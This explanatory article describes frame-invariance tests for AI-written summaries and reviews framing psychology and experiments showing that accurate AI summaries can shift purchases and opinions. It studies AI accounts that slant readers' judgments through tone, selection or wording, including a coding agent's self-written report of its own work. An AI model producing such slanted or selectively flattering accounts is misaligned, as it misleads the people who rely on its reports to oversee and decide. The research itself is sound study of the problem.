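# Frame-invariance as a test of faithfulness in AI summaries

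## What is a frame-invariance test, and what is it for?

A frame-invariance test checks whether the wording of an AI-written summary changes readers' judgments. The tester rewrites one summary in several ways, keeping the facts the same, then gives the versions to comparable readers and measures how far their judgments differ. If readers of one version approve what readers of another reject, the wording is partly determining their decisions, even when every sentence is true. The procedure doesn't appear to come from any single paper. Its parts come from the psychology of framing, research on automatic summarisation, software testing and statistics, and researchers have tried several of these parts separately.

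A frame-invariance test is needed when someone has to judge something but sees only an AI's description of it. For example, a manager might approve a plan after reading an assistant's one-page digest, a lawyer might use a summary to decide whether a long contract needs a closer look, or a programmer might accept a coding agent's overnight work based on the agent's own final report. The *account* is the text read in place of the source or the event. The *evaluator* is the reader, who can be a person or a language model. The *verdict* is the evaluator's judgment of what the account describes, such as approve or reject, or a rating out of ten. A *version* is a rewriting of an account that is meant to state the same facts.

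### Factual consistency and its limit

Researchers who study summarisation already have a standard for accounts of documents, called faithfulness or *factual consistency*, which requires that the source support every claim in the summary. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) counts a summary as faithful only if the source document entails its content. It distinguishes this from factuality, for which support from general knowledge of the world is enough. For example, *SummaC* (2021) describes a case where a summary adds a true piece of background that the document lacks, which makes the summary accurate but inconsistent with the source.

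A summary is faithful if the source supports what it says, however much of the source it leaves out. Published annotation guidelines make this explicit. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, built a benchmark from English and Chinese summaries by eight models. For each summary sentence, one language model argues that the sentence is faithful and a second argues that it is not. A third, the Adjudicator, weighs the two arguments in a report that human annotators see when they label the sentence. Under the Adjudicator's instructions, a sentence is factually consistent "even if it omits specific details", whether it omits one, some or all of them.

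Other work applies the same rule. Koupaee and colleagues had debating models write down the guidelines they relied on while judging labelled examples. Under one guideline that led to correct labels, a summary sentence need not cover every aspect of the document, provided it accurately represents the part it summarises. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a news summary about Chelsea and the footballer Yoshinori Muto that left out details from the article but that expert annotators rated 5.0 out of 5.0 for consistency. A model trained to penalise lost facts gave the summary and article a similarity of only 0.45, while the model it was built on gave them 0.91. The paper classes the low score as a failure of the new model because any summary leaves things out.

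That rule is sensible, because a summary has to leave things out. Evaluators who care about omission score it separately. Min and colleagues measure completeness, the share of key facts listed by the benchmark's makers that a summary captures. On English documents, three commercial models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) averaged 87% for faithfulness and 52.5% for completeness.

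Most differences in wording affect neither score. The Adjudicator's instructions permit paraphrase as long as it preserves the original meaning. But opinions or biases that annotators cannot trace to the source count as errors, and the model that defends a sentence must check that words such as "only" and "most" match the source in strength. A summariser can meet all these requirements and still choose whether to report the successes or the failures.

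### Framing

That choice can matter a great deal. In the classic demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave short questionnaires to university students. Two separate groups read that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and each group chose between two programmes.

One group of 152 people chose between Program A, under which "200 people will be saved," and Program B, which offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving no one. Another group of 155 chose between Program C, under which "400 people will die," and Program D, which offered a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Programs A and C are identical, since saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, and B and D are the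 same gamble. Yet 72% of the group that read about lives saved chose the certain option, compared with 22% of the group that read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

They argued that a preference should stay the same when the frame changes, just as a mountain that looks taller than its neighbour from the east should not look shorter from the west. Later writers dispute whether breaking this requirement is always irrational.

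Both descriptions would pass a factual-consistency check, which is troubling for people who read summaries. An annotator with the scientists' estimates would find full support for "200 people will be saved" and for "400 people will die". The size of the shift may not carry over to AI summaries, however. The students answered a puzzle of a few lines with one salient number, whereas an AI's account of a project may run to a page and contain dozens of facts. How much such accounts influence their readers has to be measured separately.

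Researchers use "framing" for two different things, and the test deals with one of them. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, defines *equivalence framing* as presenting the same aspect of an issue in logically equivalent ways, as when one speaker reports that two-thirds of voters favour a policy and another that one-third oppose it. *Emphasis framing* selects different aspects of the issue, such as the moral consequences of homelessness in one article and its economic cost in another. Druckman (2001) gives an example of each. Under emphasis framing, people's opinions of a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they hear of it as a question of free speech or of public safety. Under equivalence framing, their preferences between policies against a disease can depend on whether they hear the same outcomes described as lives saved or lives lost.

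Equivalence framing also includes changes of scale, such as a count per day against a count per year. Brugman's encyclopedia entry illustrates this with 100 families losing their homes each day, restated as 3,650 a year. The correct total is 36,500. The error shows how easily a restatement can look equivalent when it isn't.

A frame-invariance test addresses only equivalence framing, where accounts present the same facts in different ways. When two accounts select different facts, their readers have different grounds for judgment and may properly reach different verdicts. When the facts are the same, they can't explain a difference between the verdicts. Covering only equivalence framing is a real limitation. In a review of framing experiments in political communication that Brugman cites, about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames, and public figures who want to win an argument regularly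 choose which facts to mention as well as how to put them.

Reordering is a borderline case. Moving a cost increase from the last sentence to the first makes it more prominent, which seems like emphasis, but does not add or remove any facts. The test therefore treats the two versions as equivalent.

### The four steps

The procedure itself is short.

1. Write versions. The tester takes the account and rewrites it several times, changing the vocabulary, the order of the facts, or the choice between gains and losses, and leaving the facts alone.
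2. Certify them as equivalent. Someone compares each version with the original, fact by fact, and discards any version that adds a fact, loses one or alters one.
3. Collect verdicts. Comparable evaluators each read one version and answer the same question about what it describes.
4. Compare. The tester measures how far the verdicts differ between versions and sets the difference against a limit chosen beforehand.

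Studies with other aims provide precedents for the writing step. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) used a model to paraphrase summaries, with strict instructions not to omit information or alter meaning, to test whether automatic factuality scores stayed the same. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) uses prompts to request a summary that is about 50% longer without new information, about 50% shorter without dropping any key fact, or suited to another audience.

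Certification has precedents too. In *Framing Matters* (2026), three human annotators and a language model graded reframed texts on a rubric that runs from all core facts preserved to several central facts changed. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) is the closest precedent for the first two steps combined. Its benchmark breaks each of 60 news articles into six to ten atomic facts and supplies nine framed versions of each article, some favourable to the person or body concerned and some unfavourable, all checked for preserved facts and unsupported additions. One task is to rewrite a framed article with as little framing as possible, which differs from asking readers for a verdict.

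Tversky and Kahneman followed the last two steps in 1981, giving each wording to a separate group and comparing the shares that chose each option. Separate groups matter because an evaluator who reads both wordings may notice that they match and answer consistently for that reason alone.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a hospital has tried an AI scheduling tool, and an AI system has written an account of the result. The evaluators are managers at other hospitals who know about the trial only from this account. They are asked one question, whether the hospital should keep the tool.

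| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | A hospital tried an AI scheduling tool with 600 patients. Staff saw 540 of the 600 within four hours. Costs rose 8%. Nurses reported fewer interruptions. |
| Paraphrase | A hospital ran a trial of an AI tool for scheduling, which covered 600 patients. Of these, 540 saw a member of staff in four hours or less. Costs went up by 8%, and nurses said that they had fewer interruptions. |
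| Reordering | A hospital tried an AI scheduling tool with 600 patients. Costs rose 8%. Nurses reported fewer interruptions. Staff saw 540 of the 600 within four hours. |
| Loss version | A hospital tried an AI scheduling tool with 600 patients. Of the 600, 60 waited longer than four hours. Costs rose 8%. Nurses reported fewer interruptions. |

The paraphrase changes words and sentence breaks. The reordering keeps every original sentence but puts the cost first among the results and the waiting times last. The loss version changes only one sentence, reporting the 10% who waited longer instead of the 90% who did not.

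Even in this example, the certifier has to check that the two versions are equivalent. "Staff saw 540 within four hours" and "60 waited longer" match only if all 600 patients stayed until someone saw them. If a dozen of the other 60 went home after an hour, the original would still be true but the loss version would be false. The example therefore specifies that nobody left.

Now suppose that 70 of 100 managers who read the original would keep the tool, compared with 50 of 100 who read the loss version. Both groups learned the same facts about the trial, so the gap of 20 percentage points comes from either the wording or chance differences between the groups, and distinguishing the two requires statistics. Even if the same number in each group had chosen to keep the tool, the managers would still have lacked information they might want, such as the share of patients whom staff saw within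 four hours before the tool arrived. All four versions leave that figure out, so comparing them cannot reveal the omission.

### Why the standard is checkable

People who call a summary slanted are usually comparing it with an imagined neutral one, which is hard to produce. Neither "540 within four hours" nor "60 waited longer" is the more neutral wording. A summary that gave both numbers would still have to put one first, and it would use twice as many words on waiting times as on costs. The frame-invariance test avoids this problem by comparing versions with one another, without treating any of them, including the original, as the reference.

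The tester also does not need to know the right verdict. One manager may think calmer wards are worth an 8% rise in costs while another thinks the idea absurd, and both can take part, provided that managers of each sort are spread evenly across the versions. Similarly, both programmes in the disease problem save 200 people on average, so the averages do not determine which is better, and the shift from 72% to 22% is evidence that wording had an effect, whichever programme one prefers.

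Unlike a frame-invariance test, a completeness score requires somebody to decide which facts are essential. Min and colleagues had one model draft the key facts and three models vote on whether each was useful, correct and in the right category. The procedure is careful, but a different list would produce different scores. A frame-invariance test does not need the source, since the certifier compares each version with the account. This is useful when the account is the only record available, as it may be for the programmer with the overnight agent. Without the source, however, a false account can pass if it is faithfully reworded, so the test can supplement a factual consistency check but cannot replace it.

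The test still depends on human or machine judgment, chiefly about whether two versions state the same facts. This is easier to agree on than whether a summary is fair. Two managers who disagree about the scheduling tool can still quickly agree that if 540 of 600 patients waited no more than four hours and nobody left early, the other 60 waited longer.

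## Do accurate AI summaries change what readers decide?

Experiments with human readers show that AI summaries can change what people say they would buy and, by smaller amounts, what they think about public issues. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from wording. A summary can omit facts, get them wrong, or describe the same facts in different terms, and a frame-invariance test concerns only the last of these. Most experimenters compare a summary with its source or with no summary at all, so their results can reflect all three.

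### Reviews that change their tone

The largest reported effect comes from Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. They measured how often language models change a text's tone when summarising it, then tested whether such a change affects purchases.

The team had six models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters CNN and NPR. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the team counted a framing change whenever the two labels differed. On average across the six models, this happened in 26.42% of cases.

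An earlier preprint, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gave 21.86% for four models. The published figure is higher because it includes two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. Alessa and colleagues report in their replies to peer reviewers that these two changed the label of about 27% of reviews and more than 40% of interviews. All six models are small or old by 2026 standards, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

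Some of the changes are probably labelling errors. When the team checked GPT-4o-mini on 500 Amazon reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it made independent errors on 8% of reviews and 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would get different labels without any real change in tone. That is close to the 14.5% to 16% reported for three of the four original models on Amazon reviews. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a review that is hard to classify often has a summary that is hard to classify in the same way. The true number of false changes should therefore be lower, but the reported rate is still best read as an upper estimate.

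A label can also change while every claim stays true. In an example from the preprint, a customer praised a Samsung tablet for its price, apps, speed and weight, complained about its storage, battery and connection, and decided to return it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary spent half a sentence on the praise and the rest on the complaints and the return. The summary is factually consistent because the review supports each of its claims, yet the label went from neutral to negative. Most of that change comes from selection, since the summary left out that the tablet was light, attractive and sometimes very fast.

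Alessa and colleagues also measured what they call primacy bias, a tendency to draw too heavily on the start of the source. They cut each source into three equal parts and converted the parts and the summary into vectors, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first part exceeded its similarity to the middle part by more than 0.05, and found primacy bias in 10.12% of cases. One reviewer called the threshold arbitrary and objected that the measure ignores the end of the source. The researchers conceded that 0.05 was a simple heuristic. The score measures which part of a source the model used, so it is another measure of selection and doesn't test how readers respond to the order of facts in the summary.

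### The purchase study

UC San Diego's news report *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for readers of the originals, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

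The purchase rates, rounded to 84% and 52%, differ by 32 percentage points. That is a relative increase of about 60%, although the abstract describes people as "32% more likely" to purchase, a phrase that news reports repeated. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading the summary.

Alessa and colleagues told a reviewer that they had shown participants summaries in which a model had changed the framing from neutral or negative to positive. Such changes are rare, accounting for about 4% of the Amazon summaries written by each of the four models in the preprint. The most common change was from positive to neutral. So the study shows how much a wrongly positive summary can influence a buyer. An average summary might have a far smaller effect, or might even discourage purchases.

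The difference in purchases is also less certain than the reported chi-squared value of 78 implies. With two groups and two possible answers, this statistic can't exceed the total number of answers, so the 70 participants must have judged several products each. A standard chi-squared test treats every answer as independent, but answers from one person tend to resemble each other. The gap is wide enough that the direction of the effect is probably correct.

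However, the study does not show that wording caused the gap. A summary that turns a negative review into a positive one has probably dropped complaints, softened them or misreported them, and the study does not separate these. Its readers may have had less negative information. A reviewer of the paper also objected that a small shift in tone might be reasonable editing and that there were no human summarisers for comparison. The authors replied that a summary of a single review should preserve the customer's judgment, but agreed that they could not say whether the models were worse than people.

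None of the 18 remedies that the team tried solved the problem across the board, as UC San Diego reports. The preprint gives detailed results for one model, Llama-3-8B, whose summaries of Amazon reviews changed the label in 14.5% of cases without any remedy:

| Method | Framing changes | Primacy bias |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Make negative words less likely during generation | 13.6% | 18.4% |
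| Summarise the beginning, middle and end separately | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Tell the model to be unbiased and keep the sentiment | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Shuffle the sentences of the review first | 21.2% | 11.5% |

The best method for tone reduced framing changes by less than one percentage point and more than doubled primacy bias. Simply instructing the model to be unbiased gave slightly worse results on reviews than no intervention. On interviews, it reduced framing changes slightly, from 21.9% to 21.0%.

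### Hotel summaries and sales

Other researchers have found summaries that are more positive than the reviews they summarise. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 hotels in 21 American cities with 96,630 of their customer reviews. They scored both with VADER, a tool that rates the sentiment of a text from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for the hotels travellers most need to be warned about, those with low ratings and those with few reviews.

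This appears to conflict with the Amazon results, in which models more often toned down praise, but each Amazon summary condensed one review, whereas each TripAdvisor summary condenses about a hundred. If nine guests love a hotel and one hates it, the average score will be lower than a typical review's, and a summary of the majority view will look inflated beside that average. This may explain some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.71. Quan and Shen did not ask anyone to choose a hotel, so their figures describe what travellers read and not any effect on bookings.

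Two studies of online platforms looked at sales. *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?* (Wang and Wang, 2025) found in Amazon data that AI summaries of reviews promote purchases, especially of products with higher average ratings. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reported a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. Summaries with insights that did not repeat other information were particularly effective at raising the number of orders.

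The Trip.com result suggests that part of the effect of summaries comes from giving customers useful information. A summary may mention a quiet courtyard that a customer would have missed on page six of the reviews. If the customer then books, that isn't evidence that the summary distorted the reviews. Studies that compare sales with and without a summary can't distinguish the effect of useful information from the effect of persuasive wording.

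### Opinions on public questions

Shoppers may have little at stake when choosing a headlamp. Other researchers have tested whether summaries affect views on strikes, schools and public policy, where people often already have opinions.

In one of these experiments, Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell, Keitaro Okura and Thomas Davidson kept all the AI summaries factually accurate and varied only framing, tone and emphasis. Their paper appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus, and *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes it for the news site PsyPost. The 1,912 participants closely matched the demographic makeup of the United States. Each read short accounts of two events that few Americans know well, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests for better academic representation of ethnic minorities. Some participants read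 the Wikipedia entries, while others read summaries by the chatbot GPT-4o, which had received either a neutral request or an instruction to write with a liberal or a conservative slant.

Participants then gave their views on labour strikes and on using school curricula to advance social justice. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of summaries requested with a neutral prompt averaged 3.57. Summaries with a liberal slant moved readers of every political leaning in the liberal direction, while those with a conservative slant mainly moved readers who were already conservative.

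A shift of 0.10 is small, one fortieth of the scale's range. Karell called the effects modest and told Dolan he had half expected to find none. He thought opinions shifted because the events were obscure, and that summaries of the September 11, 2001 attacks would probably have changed nobody's mind. Still, the shift occurred after one short reading, with no false statements and no request for a slant. Of the experiments here, this one gives the most direct evidence that accurate AI summaries can change opinions.

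The study is weaker evidence about wording, because a chatbot and Wikipedia's editors may choose different facts about a strike, and a slanted writer certainly can. In a summary of a few paragraphs, "emphasis" usually means that some facts get a sentence and others get none. The researchers ruled out error as an explanation, but not selection or wording.

The same difficulty affects a larger experiment on search engines. Researchers showed 2,004 participants mock pages of search results on four publicly debated topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one, at the top or in the middle, that stressed either benefits or harms. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before they collected data, which limits the scope for picking out favourable results afterwards. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw one reported attitudes, intentions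 and policy preferences closer to its stance. The size of the effect varied with participants' familiarity with the issue and trust in AI.

This is emphasis framing, since a text on the harms of a practice and a text on its benefits normally contain different facts. Readers can therefore have good reason to move towards a summary's stance. The experiment shows that search summaries influence people, but it can't show whether rewording the summaries would change how much influence they have.

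A summary can also keep readers from changing their minds. In *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026), 144 participants read simulated social media discussions with two kinds of AI summary. Summaries that gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed increased conformity with the majority beyond the effect of reading the comments alone. Prose summaries of polarised threads gave participants a false impression of balance, and their opinions changed less.

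The two summaries describe the same thread, but they differ in more than wording, since the percentages contain information that the prose may lack. Knowing that 80% of commenters agree is different from knowing that commenters raised points on both sides. The experiment still illustrates a practical problem with checking only whether a summary persuades its readers. If a summary weakens an argument that would have convinced people, its readers will appear unaffected unless they are compared with people who read the original thread.

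### Measuring framing without readers

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers score the text instead. The largest such effort for AI summaries is the benchmark in *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025). It covers 15,499 summaries that 27 systems produced from BBC news articles. The articles come from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with a one-sentence summary by a human writer.

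Pastorino and Moosavi call a summary framed if it presents the article through a recognisable interpretation, whether by selective emphasis, omission, loaded wording or the assignment of blame. In one of their examples, the human summary reports that, according to a study, shops in South Africa sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A system's summary of the same article describes a growing scandal over meat products that contain animals. Only the system's summary is framed, but it also differs in content because it leaves out the study and the species.

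A jury of three OpenAI models labelled every summary as framed or not framed by majority vote. To check the jury, an expert in linguistics labelled a random sample of 320 summaries, and a second expert helped to settle uncertain cases. Agreement between the jury and the expert labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.61. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

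κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zero means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By a common convention 0.61 falls just inside the range called substantial.

Experts labeled as framed 77.8% of the summaries that the jury called framed and 16.3% of those it called not framed. Overall agreement is therefore between 77.8% and 83.7%, so the jury and the experts disagree on about one summary in five. The jury makes too many errors to be relied on for any single summary, though it may be accurate enough for averages over thousands.

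Pastorino and Moosavi correct the averages for these errors. Each summary that the jury calls framed contributes 0.778 to a system's framing rate, and every other summary contributes 0.163. If the jury flags a share *q* of a system's summaries, the corrected rate is therefore

0.163 + 0.615*q*

A system gets 16.3% even if the jury never flags it, and 77.8% if the jury always does. On this scale, human writers scored about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often exceeded the human rates on both topics. Models given additional training on XSum had lower rates than the original models.

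The correction assumes that the jury makes the same errors on every kind of text. All 320 summaries in the expert sample came from models, about a dozen per system on average, so the sample does not show how the jury treats human writing. If the three language models on the jury see framing more readily in fluent machine prose than in a BBC journalist's sentence, the comparison with humans will be off by an unknown amount. Kappa also does not show how well experts agree with one another, because it compares the jury with a single set of expert labels. Two linguists working separately might disagree about the South African meat example as often as the jury disagreed with the experts.

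Even a perfect jury could not show whether framed summaries change readers' decisions, because nobody in this study made a decision after reading one. A sentence that a linguist finds loaded may not affect what a reader decides, and a jury looking for loaded words or blame could easily pass a plain but influential sentence such as Tversky and Kahneman's "200 people will be saved".

### Which results isolate wording?

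Two of these experiments isolate the position of a text, which is close to wording, but none isolates wording itself by comparing two texts matched fact by fact, as a frame-invariance test requires.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 278 participants decided whether to buy four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first saw the product's Amazon description, then read an AI summary of reviews and a set of customer reviews, in either order. After each of these three stages, they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

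By the last stage, people in both orders had read the same kinds of material, so the effect of order can be separated from that of content. Order was the most important factor. People anchored their later judgments on the first source they read, and only customer reviews could displace an existing anchor. AI summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, while the reviews had similar influence in either position. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them.

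The anchoring may be stronger here than in ordinary shopping, because participants had to state an opinion after the first source and may have wanted to stay consistent with it. The experiment also swapped the order of two whole documents, so it does not show how much a much smaller change would matter, such as moving a cost increase from the end of a summary to its beginning.

The same experiment included positive and negative AI summaries, and the negative ones had the larger effect. The researchers made the negative versions by keeping the sentence structure and reversing the claims, so a camera with fast autofocus in one summary had slow autofocus in the other. This result is therefore not about wording, because a buyer who understood the reviews would treat the two cameras differently.

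The search experiment also isolated the effect of position, by placing summaries at the top or in the middle of the page. Those at the top had a stronger effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support. Some people may never have read as far as the middle of the page, which would be a simpler explanation than anchoring.

Another experiment, at the University of Delaware, tested something closer to tone. Researchers used language models to rewrite real news articles so that their sentiment was neutral or extreme and their coverage balanced or one-sided. In a talk on the results, Sensify Lab (2026) reported that extreme sentiment made readers perceive more bias and strengthened negative emotions such as disgust and anxiety, while one-sidedness had little effect. However, these are judgments of the article, and a reader who finds a report hysterical can still reach the same verdict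 on the events as they would from a neutral report, or discount the hysteria and reach a more lenient one.

The missing experiment would have separate groups read two AI summaries with the same facts and then judge what the summaries describe. The history experiment already provides most of the materials. A researcher could list the facts in the liberal and conservative summaries of the Seattle strike, cut both texts back to the facts they share, and give the shortened versions to new readers. If opinions about strikes still differed by more than chance would predict, the choice of facts could not explain the difference.

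## When should a verdict stay the same under rewording, and when may it change?

A verdict should stay the same under rewording if the evaluator learns the same things from both versions and has values definite enough to settle the question. If either condition fails, the verdict can reasonably change. So when verdicts differ, the evaluator may have made an error, may have learned different things from two versions that state the same facts, or may have values that leave the question open. Psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about which of these explains the classic framing results, and most of their arguments also apply to AI summaries.

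### Description invariance

Decision theorists hold that a thing should receive the same evaluation under equivalent descriptions, a principle they call *description invariance*, or extensionality. *Description invariance* (Fisher, 2023) illustrates it with the Roman orator known in English as both Cicero and Tully. Someone who knows everything about this man can't learn anything from a speaker's choice of name. If she still rates Cicero's oratory above Tully's, she holds inconsistent opinions of the same thing, and such opinions would leave her unable to make ordinary decisions. A hospital manager would have the same problem if he wanted to keep a scheduling tool described as letting staff see 540 of 600 patients on time but drop the same tool described as leaving 60 of 600 waiting, because he can't do both.

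If the manager's values rank keeping the tool against dropping it, and both versions give him the same information, at most one of the two verdicts can be better. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out that this reasoning depends on two assumptions that researchers rarely state. One is that the wordings convey the same information relevant to the choice. The other is that a rational person's values always rank the options. They argue that both assumptions often fail.

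Fisher reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the fact that real people don't know everything. She imagines a history student who admires Cicero's speeches against Catiline, thinks little of Tully's legal defences, and has no idea that they are the same man. The student rates one thing in two ways, but he isn't being inconsistent, because he doesn't know it is one thing. The principle therefore needs an exception for people who don't know that two descriptions refer to the same thing.

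Ignorance alone does not excuse different evaluations, however. Fisher also describes a customer who has tried on several dresses. The last was yellow and, unknown to her, made by Givenchy. If she would rate its fit higher when the shop assistant calls it "the Givenchy one" than when he calls it "the yellow one", her ignorance is no excuse, because she has already worn the dress and the brand gives her no further information about how it fits. Fisher's revised principle excuses different evaluations only if the person thinks the descriptions might refer to different things, and if the differences between those things would justify the different evaluations.

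The same distinction applies to summaries. Suppose a manager approves of a tool called a "scheduling assistant" but rejects the same tool when it is called an "automated rota system". The change is excusable if he thinks they are two products, but not if he knows they are the same product and simply dislikes the word "automated".

### The reflection test

In 1986, Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the person making the choice should judge whether two descriptions are equivalent. Under their reflection test, which Fisher quotes, two texts should lead to the same choice if that person would on reflection view them as "alternative descriptions of the same problem", even if the person never does reflect. Kahneman later explained that the decision maker should consider both problems and judge whether the differences matter enough to justify different choices. This rule is attractive because no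 experimenter imposes a theory of equivalence on anyone. In the hospital example, the tester would show managers both versions after the experiment and ask whether the differences could justify different decisions about the tool.

Tversky and Kahneman expected most people to agree that rewording should not change a verdict. In 1984 they wrote that respondents who saw their own conflicting answers were typically puzzled and wished to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues object that Tversky and Kahneman gave only anecdotes and did not report how many respondents felt this way. Frisch did count, in 1993. Among participants who had answered the two forms of the disease problem inconsistently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said that people should treat the two forms the same.

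In another experiment, McKenzie and colleagues asked participants to rate how lean some ground beef was after reading that it was "85% lean" and again after reading that it was "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. When the researchers then showed the two descriptions side by side and invited participants to change their ratings, 15% did, mostly to make them consistent. Participants who had originally given different ratings considered this slightly reasonable, scoring it 6.4 on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. The others scored giving different ratings at 3.3. After reading arguments for and against description invariance, only 2% changed their ratings of the beef.

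People who have just contradicted themselves have a motive to call the contradiction reasonable, so these scores may be too generous. Participants in another of the experiments lacked that motive because they were judging a hypothetical patient, whose doctor could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick. A pie chart showed that the two descriptions were equivalent. Just over half the participants still thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the results may depend on how they phrased the arguments, and note that a study with a different method reached rather different conclusions.

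If those findings hold up, the reflection test will often fail to confirm the result of a fact-by-fact comparison. Two versions can state the same facts, and many readers who have seen both can still think the choice between them matters.

### Numbers read as minimums

Fisher raises the opposite worry, that reflection can make two descriptions look equivalent when they were not equivalent to someone who read only one. In her example, one group reads that a basketball player made 40% of his shots, and another reads that he missed 60%. People who read "made" typically rate him higher, even though the two figures, if exact, describe the same performance.

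But people may not read these figures as exact. In ordinary speech, "I have £20" often means at least £20. On that reading, "he made 40% of his shots" means he made 40% or more, while "he missed 60%" means he made 40% or less. A reader who rates the player higher after the first description is then being sensible.

In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel tested this idea on problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's. Yeo's *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* reports that when an outcome stated only the number saved or only the number who die, as in "400 die", 64% of Mandel's participants said they read the number as a minimum and 30% as exact. In a separate experiment with 228 people, the usual framing effect appeared when Mandel wrote "at least" before the numbers and disappeared when he wrote "exactly". When the problem concerned scarce medical resources, however, most participants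 read the number saved as a maximum.

Other researchers dispute how much this explains. On the blog Data Colada, the psychologists Simmons and Nelson examined Mandel's claim and concluded that the effect persists when the wording is precise. Yeo acknowledges several failed replications, and the suspicion that participants reported a minimum reading to make their earlier decisions look sensible. McKenzie and colleagues find a minimum reading implausible for bets with stated sums of money, where framing effects also occur. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, thinks such readings are unlikely to account for the whole effect in the basketball case. On balance, the evidence suggests that some readers do take numbers as minimums, but that framing effects would remain even if nobody did.

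Even a partial effect is a problem for the reflection test. Someone who sees only "missed 60%" may read it as "at least 60%" and rate the player low. If she later sees "made 40%" beside it, the numbers add up to 100%, so she naturally reads both as exact. She now agrees that the sentences describe the same performance, which makes her earlier rating irrational under the reflection test, even though it was reasonable given how she read the sentence then. Fisher admits that this shift in interpretation is speculative and needs evidence. She makes the narrower claim that an interpretation formed in one context doesn't automatically override one formed in another. She therefore amends the principle again, so that it applies to descriptions as the person interprets them in the context of the evaluation.

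The person who certifies versions for a frame-invariance test sees both of them. Given "staff saw 540 of the 600 within four hours" and "60 waited longer", the certifier notices that the numbers add up and passes the pair. A manager who receives only the loss version, "60 waited longer", may take it to mean that at least 60 patients did. His harsher verdict would then come from a difference in what he understood the versions to say, so it would be a mistake to blame him for it.

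Yeo argues that doctors should avoid the problem by writing "exactly 10 die" or by giving both figures, as in "90 survive, 10 die". A tester who wants to compare gain wording with loss wording can use only the first option, because an account that gives both figures no longer presents the result as only a gain or only a loss.

### What a choice of wording implies

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* that two wordings can differ in a way that matters even if every reader takes the numbers as exact. They call wordings *information equivalent* if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker uses. Logically equivalent wordings often fail this standard, because speakers don't choose between them at random. *Information leakage* is what a listener can reasonably infer from the speaker's choice.

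The simplest example is a glass of water. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it was full a moment ago, and listeners seem to know this. In an experiment by McKenzie and Nelson, described in Fisher's earlier paper, participants read that Mary had returned to her kitchen to find that the contents of a glass had changed. 50% of participants thought the glass had previously been full rather than empty when Mary said it was now half full, compared with 80% when she said it was half empty. Sher and McKenzie found the same pattern in behaviour. Their participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one, stopping halfway, and then placed one cup at the edge of the table. Those asked for "a half-empty cup" were more likely to choose the one that had started full.

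Wording can also reveal what a speaker thinks of something. In a 1989 study, people acting as research supervisors gave more money to a team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie later described either an impressive or an unimpressive team to new participants and asked them to report its record to a manager. Participants who read about the impressive team were more likely to report its successes. A manager who hears about successes can therefore reasonably suspect that the speaker approves of the team. Levy (2022) describes such framing as implicit testimony, which a rational listener will respond to as they would to other testimony.

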